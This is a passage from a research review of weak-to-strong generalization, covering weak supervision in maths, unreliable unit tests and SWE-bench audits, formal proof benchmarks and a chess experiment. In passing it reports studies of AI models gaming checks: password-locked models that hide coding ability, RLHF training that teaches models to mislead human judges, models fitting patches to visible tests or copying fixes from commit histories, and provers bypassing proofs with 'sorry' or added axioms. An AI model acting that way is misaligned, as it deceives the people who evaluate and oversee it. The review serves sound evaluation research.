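*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that the form of the reasoning matters. The supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on maths. The students were larger Qwen models without this training. Each student imitated one solution per problem from the harder levels of MATH. The ceiling was the same student trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using rewards for correct answers.

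One of the supervisors, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 59.0% on the MATH test. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 60.2% before training and 71.2% after naive fine-tuning. It gained 11 points from imitating a supervisor that was no better at getting answers right, and recovered 57.55% of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling of 80.2%.

In another run, the student trained on only those supervisor solutions that had correct final answers. It reached 79.0%, recovering 94.34% of the gap. The paper's abstract highlights this figure, but selecting those solutions requires an answer key for the training problems. The 57.55% result is the one that applies when nobody can check the supervisor's answers.

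A student trained only on solutions with wrong final answers scored 70.2%, almost as much as with the full set. The same student model scored 67.2% when its teacher had 32 billion parameters but no reasoning training, four points lower than with the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's way of reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy. In one example, the student gave a wrong answer in 307 tokens (word fragments) before training and a correct one in 984 tokens afterward, even though its teacher had made a numerical error.

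Some of the improvement may simply come from the student imitating the supervisor's answer format, which the checker could read. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the untrained 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.14%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the checker couldn't read many of its answers. This problem is probably smaller on the MATH test, where the student started at 60.2%.

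There is also a limit to how weak the supervisor can be. Naive fine-tuning with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, which scored 32.2%, left the 7-billion-parameter student at 52.0%. That is well above the supervisor's score but 8 points below the student's score before training. The formula still gives a recovery of 41.25%, because it measures improvement only over the supervisor's score.

### Mostly wrong solutions to hard problems

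A supervisor that can't solve hard problems could still provide its mostly wrong solutions, or it could break the problems into easier parts and solve those correctly. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) compared these options in a simulation. The researchers collected about 42,000 difficult problems with correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini split each problem into two or three subtasks. For both the full problems and the subtasks, they then replaced a chosen share of the correct solutions with wrong ones, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The student was Llama-3-8B, which had first learned easier maths.

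On the MATH test, a student trained on hard problems with 90% wrong solutions scored about 11 points higher than one trained on subtasks with 10% wrong solutions. The scores of students trained on hard problems varied by only 4.6 points across error rates from 0% to 100%. These results fit Shi and colleagues' findings on strict filters, which remove hard questions along with the errors.

Weak supervisors that are wrong 90% of the time may still do harm. The wrong solutions in this experiment came from GPT-4o models, which are much more capable than the student, and they tended to contain only a few bad steps. With GPT-4o-mini's solutions, 90% of which had wrong final answers, the student scored 44.8% on MATH. It scored only 32.8% with solutions from another model, Command-R-2024-08, whose final answers were wrong 87.7% of the time.

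To explain the difference, He and colleagues counted the faulty steps in 60 wrong solutions from each model. On average, 40.0% of Command-R's steps were faulty, compared with 11.7% of GPT-4o-mini's. They counted a step as faulty only if it was itself illogical or irrelevant, not if it was sound but used an earlier wrong number. A truly weak supervisor probably makes errors more like Command-R's, or worse. The study therefore shows that some wrong solutions are useful, but not whether a weak model's wrong solutions are.

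Adding the subtasks to the hard problems helped slightly. With half of the hard solutions and a tenth of the subtask solutions wrong, the MATH score rose from 47.8% to 48.6%, and the average over five tests rose from 35.4% to 36.0%.

### A weak model as critic

Jin and colleagues have the weak model criticise the strong model's answer, which is an easier job than solving the problem. The strong model then revises its answer. The weak model doesn't have to know the right answer, because its critique may be as general as a warning that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking.

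Their only maths test involved no training. Qwen3-8B solved 43 of the 60 AIME problems (71.67%) on its own and 45 (75.00%) after critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 24 (40.00%) itself. When Qwen3-8B had 16 tries at each problem, critiques again raised the number solved by two.

With so few problems, chance could easily explain the gain. The comparison also lacks a control in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. Another result in the study suggests that much of the benefit may come from revision itself. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, Jin and colleagues picked out critiques that had led the strong model to turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and reused them on its other answers. Over 16 tries, the model still passed 87.99% of the tasks, compared with 77.82% without revision. On GPQA, however, the harmful critiques left the score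 slightly below the unaided one, so revision alone doesn't always help.

The researchers also train a strong student model to answer as if it had received a critique. They keep a critique for training only if it looks useful and the revised answer is correct, which they check against ground truth. On 121 held-out science questions from GPQA, the student's average score rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the last round. The study does not test whether critiques can train a better maths student without an answer key.

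### Where naive fine-tuning works

The table shows percentage scores for naive fine-tuning on the two maths datasets. The ceilings for Yang and colleagues were calculated from their published PGR.

| Study | Supervisor and student | Test | Weak floor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama2-7b, Llama2-70b | GSM8K | 33.8 | 42.4 | about 72 | 22% |
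| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2b, Llama2-70b | MATH | 11.6 | 10.0 | about 18 | −26% |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 7% |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 36% |
| Shi and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 75.7 | 51% |
| Shi and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 67B | MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 66% |
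| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 32.2 | 52.0 | 80.2 | 41% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 59.0 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 58% |

Naive fine-tuning recovered at least half of the gap with the DeepSeek models and with the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, but did poorly with the Llama 2 student and with Llama 3 on GSM8K. The supervisor's accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Gemma-2b and DeepSeek 7B had nearly equal scores on the same 500 MATH problems, and their students had similar ceilings, but the PGR was −26% for Gemma-2b's student and 66% for DeepSeek 7B's.

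Those two runs also differed in other ways. Gemma-2b had learned from the worked solutions in the dataset, while DeepSeek 7B was a finished chat model that wrote in its own style. Yang and colleagues trained only a small set of weights added to the student, while Shi and colleagues updated the whole model. The students also came from different families. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and the studies don't vary them one at a time.

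The ceilings aren't equivalent either. Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues trained their ceiling models to imitate correct solutions, while Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning. A PGR of 58% against a reinforcement learning ceiling may be a greater achievement than 66% against an imitation ceiling. Selection methods are also hard to compare, since some need only the models' own answers and others use the answer key.

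Filtering seems to matter more for written solutions than for labels. Shi and colleagues also tried their method on SciQ, a set of science questions that they treated as a classification task. Naive fine-tuning recovered about half of the gap there, and the full method added at most 11 percentage points of PGR, compared with between 39 and 113 on the maths sets.

Part of the difficulty may be that the student imitates the weak model's faulty working. In the maths run by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, which reached a PGR of 0.82 from a high starting score, the student wrote its own solutions and the weak model's answers only determined the reward. A student trained this way can still learn to give the supervisor's wrong answers, but it has no faulty working to copy. Training the same student model separately by imitation and by reward, on the same weak answers, would test this directly.

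## What do unit tests measure when the student writes code?

A test suite checks whether a program gives the expected results on a chosen set of inputs. A correct program must also work on every other valid input, and passing the tests is only partial evidence that it does. Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Test suites also reject some correct programs, but they accept many wrong ones too.

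### From a program to a score

The checker normally runs the student's program in an isolated environment with a time limit. The program fails the check if it gives a single wrong result, crashes or times out.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems the student solves when it writes one program for each. Some papers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. Researchers estimate it by sampling n programs for a problem, counting the c programs that pass, and calculating

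pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. If three of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The second figure doesn't make the student reliable, because someone still has to find the program that works. For a weak-to-strong experiment, pass@1 is the more natural measure.

The supervisor, the student and the ceiling model should also use the same sampling settings when they write programs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found that models tend to get their best pass@1 with little randomness and their best pass@100 with more.

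The software that runs the tests can itself be faulty. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers judge machine-written bug fixes. In one of these studies, correcting only the code that reads the test logs changed the verdicts on 64 fixes in one version of a benchmark and 79 in another. In an older setup, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the repaired interpreter helped to judge its own tests.

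### A wrong program that passes

Suppose the task is to return the second largest distinct value in a list, and the unit tests run the program on two lists, [1, 2, 3] and [5, 4]. A student writes a program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element.

| Input | Correct result | Program's result | In the suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| [5, 4] | 4 | 4 | Yes |
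| [3, 3, 1] | 1 | 3 | No |

The program passes both tests but ignores the word "distinct". Adding [3, 3, 1] to the suite would expose this mistake. The suite would still test only a few of the infinitely many lists the requirement covers, so it could miss other mistakes, such as one that appears only with negative numbers. The task also doesn't define a correct result for the list [7, 7].

In an example from Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT had to write a program that returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. Its program sorted the elements and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The benchmark's own tests happened not to reveal the error, but a test with the numbers 6, 8 and 1 did.

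A test may also run only part of a program. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one test input runs only 75% of a reference solution. A mistake in the other 25% couldn't affect the result of that test.

### How often wrong programs pass

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) measured how often programs that pass a dataset's tests are still wrong. For each of several datasets, people took 50 problems that a model had solved and examined one passing program per problem. They found that 60% of the programs were wrong on APPS, a large collection of programming problems; 30% on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks; and 62% on an early version of CodeContests, the paper's own dataset.

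These figures are the share of passing programs that were wrong, so they don't measure how often a wrong program passes. They also come from sampling 200 programs per problem on HumanEval, 10,000 on APPS and a million on CodeContests, which gives a model many chances to produce a wrong program that happens to pass the tests. The share would probably be lower for a student that writes one program per problem.

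Liu and colleagues measured the problem for single attempts. They created HumanEval+ by raising the average number of tests per HumanEval task from about 10 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of its 145 passing programs failed the larger suite. Some models also changed rank. ChatGPT had tied with one open model and beaten another on the original tests, but both open models beat it on HumanEval+.

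The false accepts add more points to some models' scores than to others. GPT-4 lost 12.2 percentage points on the larger suite, CodeGen-16B lost 6.1 and Vicuna-7B lost 0.6. The weakest models had few points to lose because they had passed few problems. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a lax suite can therefore raise the strong ceiling by more points than the weak floor.

When a model keeps trying until a program passes the tests, the passing program is more likely to be wrong if the model is weaker. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* by sampling at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from models of varying ability and running those that passed the original tests on the extended ones. The single attempts in Liu and colleagues' study don't show this pattern clearly. About 14% of GPT-4's passing programs were wrong, compared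 with 18% for CodeLlama-34B and 5% for Vicuna-7B, although the last figure represents one program out of 19.

The likely reason is that a weak model passes mainly easy problems with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts it also passes some hard ones with fragile code. If an experimenter has a weak supervisor resample until its program passes and then trains the student on the result, the training set would contain wrong programs, and a weaker supervisor would produce more of them.

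### Tests from real software projects

HumanEval is now too easy for many students. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 86.6% on HumanEval+ before any further training. Researchers who need harder tasks often use real software projects, where tests are less tidy.

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Each task consists of a bug report or feature request and a copy of the project's code. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the checker then runs tests from the developers' fix. The patch should make the tests that failed on the old code pass without breaking those that already passed. In 2024, software engineers reviewed tasks from the benchmark to remove faulty ones, producing a 500-task subset called SWE-bench Verified.

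Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for wrong patches among those that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three coding tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the available tests, an average of 7.8% of the accepted patches failed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

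A language model then wrote tests that would pass on either the developers' patch or the tool's patch, but not both. These tests revealed that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' patches. One of them was for an issue in SymPy, an algebra library. With a certain option off, the library reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The tool's patch skipped the check whenever the option was off, so it also let through points that did have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests never included such a point.

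Different behaviour isn't always wrong, however. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. Wu and colleagues report the counts as 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain, often apparently because the task doesn't specify what the program should do. Extrapolating from the certain cases, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong and that this inflated the tools' scores by about six points.

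### When correct programs fail

A test can also check for something that the task description doesn't include. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

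In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced a detail of the original fix. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests imported directly. The task description didn't mention that name, so a correct solution with a differently named function would fail before the tests could check its behaviour.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the task didn't describe. For example, one fix in SymPy resolved three issues with the same function. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

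OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model often failed them, so we can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified.

Overly strict tests also favour models that have memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model reproduced the parameter from the project's release notes in its reasoning. If a strong student was trained on such notes and its weak supervisor wasn't, the student's advantage looks like weak-to-strong generalization.

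In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports on an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

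The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

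Models can pass some of the broken tasks. By the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, but the top pass rate had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken tasks. A model can pass such a task because the tests are lax, or because it guesses or remembers an unstated detail. Strong models may be better at this than weak ones, so we can't assume that broken tasks lower every score equally.

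### Stronger suites and what they still miss

The usual way to fix a lax test suite is to generate more tests. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 30 difficult inputs per HumanEval task. A program then produced about 1,000 more by making small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. For about half of the tasks, the researchers also wrote rules to exclude invalid inputs. A reference solution supplied the expected result for each test.

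If the reference solution is wrong, so are the tests. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, including one that rejected 31 December as invalid because it was missing a pair of brackets. They rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

A small, well-chosen test suite can work almost as well as a much larger one. Liu and colleagues first selected tests that together ran every branch of the reference solution, about 11 per task including the original ones. This lowered GPT-4's score only from 88.4% to 86.0%. Selecting about 14 tests per task that had caught wrong programs by other models lowered it to 78.7%, close to the 76.2% on the full suite. Running a line of code evidently reveals little unless the test also checks the right result. For a weak-to-strong experiment, a good way to choose tests would be to see which ones catch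 wrong programs from models outside the experiment.

Another safeguard is to run several correct programs on each new test input and compare their outputs. *AlphaCode* created new inputs by randomly changing existing ones, and kept an input only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output. It also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests. Together, these steps reduced the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%.

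This method discards inputs for which several different outputs are correct, because the 30 programs may give different ones. It also did little to exclude correct but slow programs. After the cleanup, 46% of the passing programs were still wrong or too slow. The contest website didn't display long test inputs, and small changes to short inputs probably don't produce the large inputs that would expose a slow program.

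A real software project usually has only one accepted fix to compare with, and tests generated from it may reject valid alternatives. Wu and colleagues describe a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and found new tests tied to the developers' particular fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. After those tests were revised or removed, the suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, though some of these rejections may still be mistakes.

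When the programs stay the same, adding tests can lower the score but never raise it, whether or not the new tests are correct. A lower score alone therefore doesn't show that the suite has improved. Someone has to inspect a sample of the newly rejected programs to check whether they are actually wrong.

Model-written tests need the same scrutiny. Wu and colleagues cite a benchmark of 619 tasks. On 59% of them, the best system's tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the official fix. Only 9% of tasks had tests that also accepted every sampled patch the original benchmark counted as correct and rejected every one it counted as incorrect.

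Even a perfect test suite would measure only what the program does. Unit tests normally don't score whether it follows instructions on naming, comments and length. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that had passed the original HumanEval tests tended to follow such instructions less well than correct programs did.

### Weak supervision of written programs

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) had a student write programs rather than just label them, although they mainly studied how to recover an ability that a model hides.

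The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write good programs when its prompt contained a password, and to imitate the poor programs of a much smaller model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned this "locked" model on demonstrations without the password. The tasks came from APPS and from MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

With demonstrations from GPT-4, the model came close to the level it reached with the password. On tasks that require long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Demonstrations from Llama7B, a weak coder, raised the model above Llama7B's own score but left it below the password level, and adding more of them didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the model did better than Llama7B because it couldn't fully imitate Llama7B's errors, which is similar to what EleutherAI argued about training on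 labels.

This is naive fine-tuning, and the result resembles the modest gains in maths. But the student had already practised writing good programs during the locking stage, so its ability may have been easier to bring out than an ordinary pretrained model's. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

They also used only the 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve. This removed problems whose tests no program can pass, but kept those with lax tests. The scores may therefore count some wrong programs as correct, especially since many wrong programs passed the APPS tests in the *AlphaCode* check.

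Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct program and using no good demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability if the locked model's programs weren't too poor to begin with. The reward came from ground truth, so the result shows how well training works with a checker rather than with a weak supervisor.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used people as the supervisors. The participants had limited time to judge whether generated programs were correct, and unit tests provided the ground truth. After reinforcement learning, the model's programs convinced the participants more often but were no more likely to be correct. Without the tests, the experimenters would have seen only that approval rose.

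*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that combines a weak teacher with a checker, and its tasks include code generation. In the experiments with one teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model typically guides an 8-billion-parameter student, which also receives rewards for correct outputs.

The method compares the teacher before and after the teacher's own reinforcement learning. The difference gives a direction d, with length 1, for each token the student writes. If g is the update that the student would make from its rewards alone, the new update is

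g′ = g + λ(d · g)d

where λ is zero or positive. With g = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and λ = 1, the new update is (6, 4). The method doubles the part that lies along the teacher's direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If the rewards give no update, the teacher can't create one.

Across the experiments with one teacher, students reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than with GRPO alone. A weak model can apparently speed up training when a checker is available. But the student still learns from correct verdicts, so these experiments don't test what happens when nobody can tell which programs are right.

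### Tests for training and tests for scoring

A student that can see the tests doesn't have to solve the task. In the example with the second largest value, it could write a program that returns 2 for [1, 2, 3] and 4 for everything else. Hiding the text of the tests prevents this trick, but the student can still learn from which programs pass. If the training suites rarely contain lists with repeated values, programs that ignore repeats get full reward, so training doesn't discourage them.

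In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, models fitted their code to visible tests without any training. Two models wrote patches for 449 tasks and could revise them to pass a set of generated tests. The experimenters then scored the patches on withheld tests. Before revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the generated tests, and 50 of those (22%) failed the withheld ones. After revision, 251 passed the generated tests, and 64 of those (25%) failed the withheld ones.

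Revision therefore added 22 patches that passed the visible tests, but only eight more that passed both sets. For GPT-4o, the gains were 22 and nine. Revision helped, but much less than the visible test results suggested.

Training on unit test results can also damage other skills. *PreciseCoder* trained models to repair programs with GRPO, using only unit tests for the reward. The 4-billion-parameter model improved on new repair problems but fell from 85.9% to 64.6% on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what code does. A 9-billion-parameter model improved slightly on CruxEval. The repair score alone wouldn't have revealed the smaller model's loss, which may come from narrow training rather than from exploiting gaps in the tests.

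One flaw in this kind of training is that a normal update reinforces the whole of a successful program, including code that the tests never ran. Dou and colleagues excluded the unexecuted code from the update, which raised the final score from 35.5% to 36.1%. The small gain suggests that unexecuted code wasn't the main difficulty, at least on their dataset. They had already removed or corrected faulty APPS problems, including some with missing inputs or reference solutions that wouldn't run.

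In a weak-to-strong experiment, visible tests could be the weak supervision. A weak model would write a few tests for each problem, and the experimenters would train the student with reinforcement learning to pass them, then score it on a much stronger hidden suite. The student's score on the weak model's tests minus its score on the hidden suite, for the same problems, would measure how far it had learned to pass the tests without doing the task.

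The two suites should also come from different sources. If neither tests inputs with repeated values, code that mishandles them can still pass both, whether it comes from the student or from a ceiling model trained on similar tests. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the errors they found if they had used the original HumanEval tests for both selection and scoring.

Hidden tests can't detect a copied solution, because the copy works. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, which record earlier and later versions of the code. To prevent this, experimenters have to remove those records before the student starts.

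## What do proofs, verified programs and game moves add?

A unit test checks a program on one input, while a formal proof can show that it works on every valid input, so proofs avoid most of the false accepts that affect test suites. But a proof establishes only the statement as written, and audits of two well-known benchmarks found that many of their statements were wrong.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

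Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written by people or models. The user first states a theorem in Lean's formal language, for example that n² + n is even for every natural number n. The proof usually consists of short commands called tactics, which tell Lean to take steps such as splitting the problem into cases or simplifying an expression.

Some Lean tactics run elaborate search programs that could contain bugs, but checking a proof doesn't rely on those programs being correct. The tactics produce a full proof in a simple core language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a search program or a language model wrote it.

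A model can still cheat by skipping all or part of a proof. In Lean, it can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. It can also add the result it is supposed to prove as a new axiom. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) search model-written proofs for known bypasses of this kind, including patterns they added after seeing how models cheated in their experiments.

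In Dafny and Verus, two other verification tools, the programmer instead adds hints to the code, such as a condition that stays true throughout a loop, and an automatic solver tries to prove the rest. This saves a lot of writing, but *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such solvers handle only some kinds of proof and give little insight into why they fail.

### When the formal statement is not the problem

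Someone has to translate a problem from ordinary language into formal language before Lean can check a proof of it. The miniF2F benchmark contains 488 problems from competitions and textbooks, each written in both. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found errors in about 40% of the formal statements. Sixteen of the problems were impossible to prove as written. A missing pair of parentheses had made one true inequality unprovable.

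More often, the translation made the problem easier. In one problem, the goal is to find the largest value of AMC + AM + MC + AC when A, M and C are non-negative integers that add up to 12. The answer is 112. The formal version required only a proof that the expression never exceeds 112. This reveals the answer and doesn't require showing that some choice of numbers reaches it, so a version with 113 in place of 112 would also have been provable.

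Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 statements and tested five provers (models that write formal proofs) on the original and corrected versions. Each prover had 32 attempts per problem. The last two columns cover the 45 test problems that the original translations had simplified most.

| Prover | Original test set | Corrected test set | Solved before correction, of 45 | Solved after correction, of 45 |
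|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 21 | 10 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 33 | 13 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 33 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 37 | 27 |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 42 | 36 |

All the provers did worse on the corrected test set, even though it included 13 repaired problems that had been impossible to prove. On the 45 most simplified problems, the two weakest provers lost more than half of their successes, while the strongest lost only a seventh. Easy versions of hard problems can therefore hide much of the difference between weak and strong models.

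Models can also do the translating, but then someone has to check the translations. On the original test set, a model judge found a faithful translation by Herald, a specialised translation model, for 97.5% of the problems, while Lean experts approved only 62.7%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the judge could accept any of up to 128 translations per problem, while the experts looked only at the first one that compiled. When Herald wrote one translation per problem, the judge was stricter than the experts, approving 49.6% against their 55.3%. The judge's 97.5% is probably so high largely because it had many chances to accept a wrong translation.

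These errors carry over to the proofs. When another translation model, Kimina, supplied the statements for Goedel-V2 to prove, the pair produced valid proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems. Excluding proofs of heavily simplified statements, the score was 49.2%.

Corrected statements need checking too. One multiple-choice problem in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* has 0, 1, 2 and log₂5 among its options, but the corrected formal version offers 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. A prover can still succeed because the right answer, 2, happens to be on both lists.

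### A sorting program that doesn't sort

To verify a program, someone has to write a specification, a formal description of what the program must do. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return an ordered list. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no elements in the wrong order. The proof is trivial, and the checker correctly accepts it even though the program doesn't sort its input. Adding requirements doesn't immediately solve this problem.

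| The output must be | Output for [3, 1, 2] that meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| An ordered list | [] |
| An ordered list of the same length | [0, 0, 0] |
| An ordered list of the same length, using only numbers from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| An ordered rearrangement of the input | [1, 2, 3] only |

Researchers can test a specification by checking that it rejects wrong outputs. Ye and colleagues do this in VERINA, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. One task is to remove the element at a given position from a list. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and position 2, counting from zero, the correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5].

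The specification has three requirements, and a separate wrong output tests each of them. The output [1, 2, 4] is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an element before the gap, and [1, 2, 4, 4] changes one after it. If the specification accepted any of these outputs, the matching requirement would need repair. The median task in VERINA has 12 such negative tests. Such tests can't rule out every weakness, but they would easily catch the empty list in the sorting example.

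### The state of verified-code benchmarks

In 2025, writing proofs was much harder for models than writing programs. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks in the VERINA benchmark but successful proofs for only 4.9%. A specialised prover reached 11.2% in one attempt and 20.1% when it could revise its proof up to 64 times using Lean's error messages.

Bursuc and colleagues tested "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. They report success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, usually with five attempts per task. The tasks differ between languages, so the rates don't measure exactly how much harder Lean is. In a random sample of translated specifications, the researchers found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy.

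They also report that success on DafnyBench, an older benchmark, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. On this benchmark, models restore missing proof hints to existing programs rather than write new programs. The 96% is the share of tasks that at least one of the models solved. The best single model reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that describes the same test.

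The most detailed results from 2026 concern *CLEVER* (2025), which adapts 161 HumanEval tasks to Lean. The model first writes a formal specification from a plain-language description and proves that it is equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave every CLEVER task to three AI agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers concluded that 80 of the reference specifications were arguably wrong. Four tasks were infeasible for other reasons, including two that depended on unsolved mathematical conjectures. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

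Fifteen of the faulty specifications used "and" instead of "if". For example, a specification might be meant to require that if a list isn't empty, the program returns its largest element. With "and", it requires both that the list isn't empty and that the program returns its largest element, so no program can satisfy it when the list is empty. Another 12 had mistakes in the order of operations, and 21 were based on a misreading of the description.

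Proving programs correct doesn't reliably expose such faults. The proof stage revealed only about half of the faulty references. The Claude agent proved programs correct against 34 of the others, and did so more often when the fault had weakened the specification. These proofs were all valid, but they showed that the programs met the wrong requirements.

CLEVER's equivalence check has a loophole as well. For two specifications P and Q, the model has to prove that

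for every program f: (f satisfies P on all inputs) ⇔ (f satisfies Q on all inputs).

If no program f can satisfy either P or Q, both sides of the equivalence are always false, so the equivalence is true even when P and Q describe unrelated tasks. The Claude agent proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working program for each.

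The equivalence check can also reject good specifications. For 13 tasks with sound references, the description allowed more than one reasonable reading, and the Claude agent never produced the one the reference used. Asking it for several readings at once barely helped. A single reference answer causes the same problem when a question has several correct answers.

Under CLEVER's own rules, the best agent completed 59 of the 161 tasks, compared with one task in the original study, which used earlier models and a ten-minute limit. When the agents could instead prove their programs correct against their own specifications, the Claude agent completed 151 of the 157 feasible tasks (96.2%). This second score partly depends on a model's judgment, even though the proofs are formal, because the agents themselves judged whether a specification was a valid reading of the description, with some inspection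 by the researchers.

### The chess experiment

Burns and colleagues used one generative task, chess puzzles from the website Lichess, in which the player must find the best move in a given position. The prompt listed all the moves leading to the position, and the model wrote the next one. Many puzzles require several moves, but only the first counted.

The models had already learned some chess, because their pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher. But these games record the moves people played, which aren't always the best ones.

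The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, then generated its most likely move for each of another 50,000. The student trained on those moves for five epochs. Both models were tested on the same 5,000 new puzzles.

With the smallest supervisors, naive fine-tuning gave a PGR close to zero. When the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, PGR could exceed 40%. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues later found the same in maths with their smallest supervisor.

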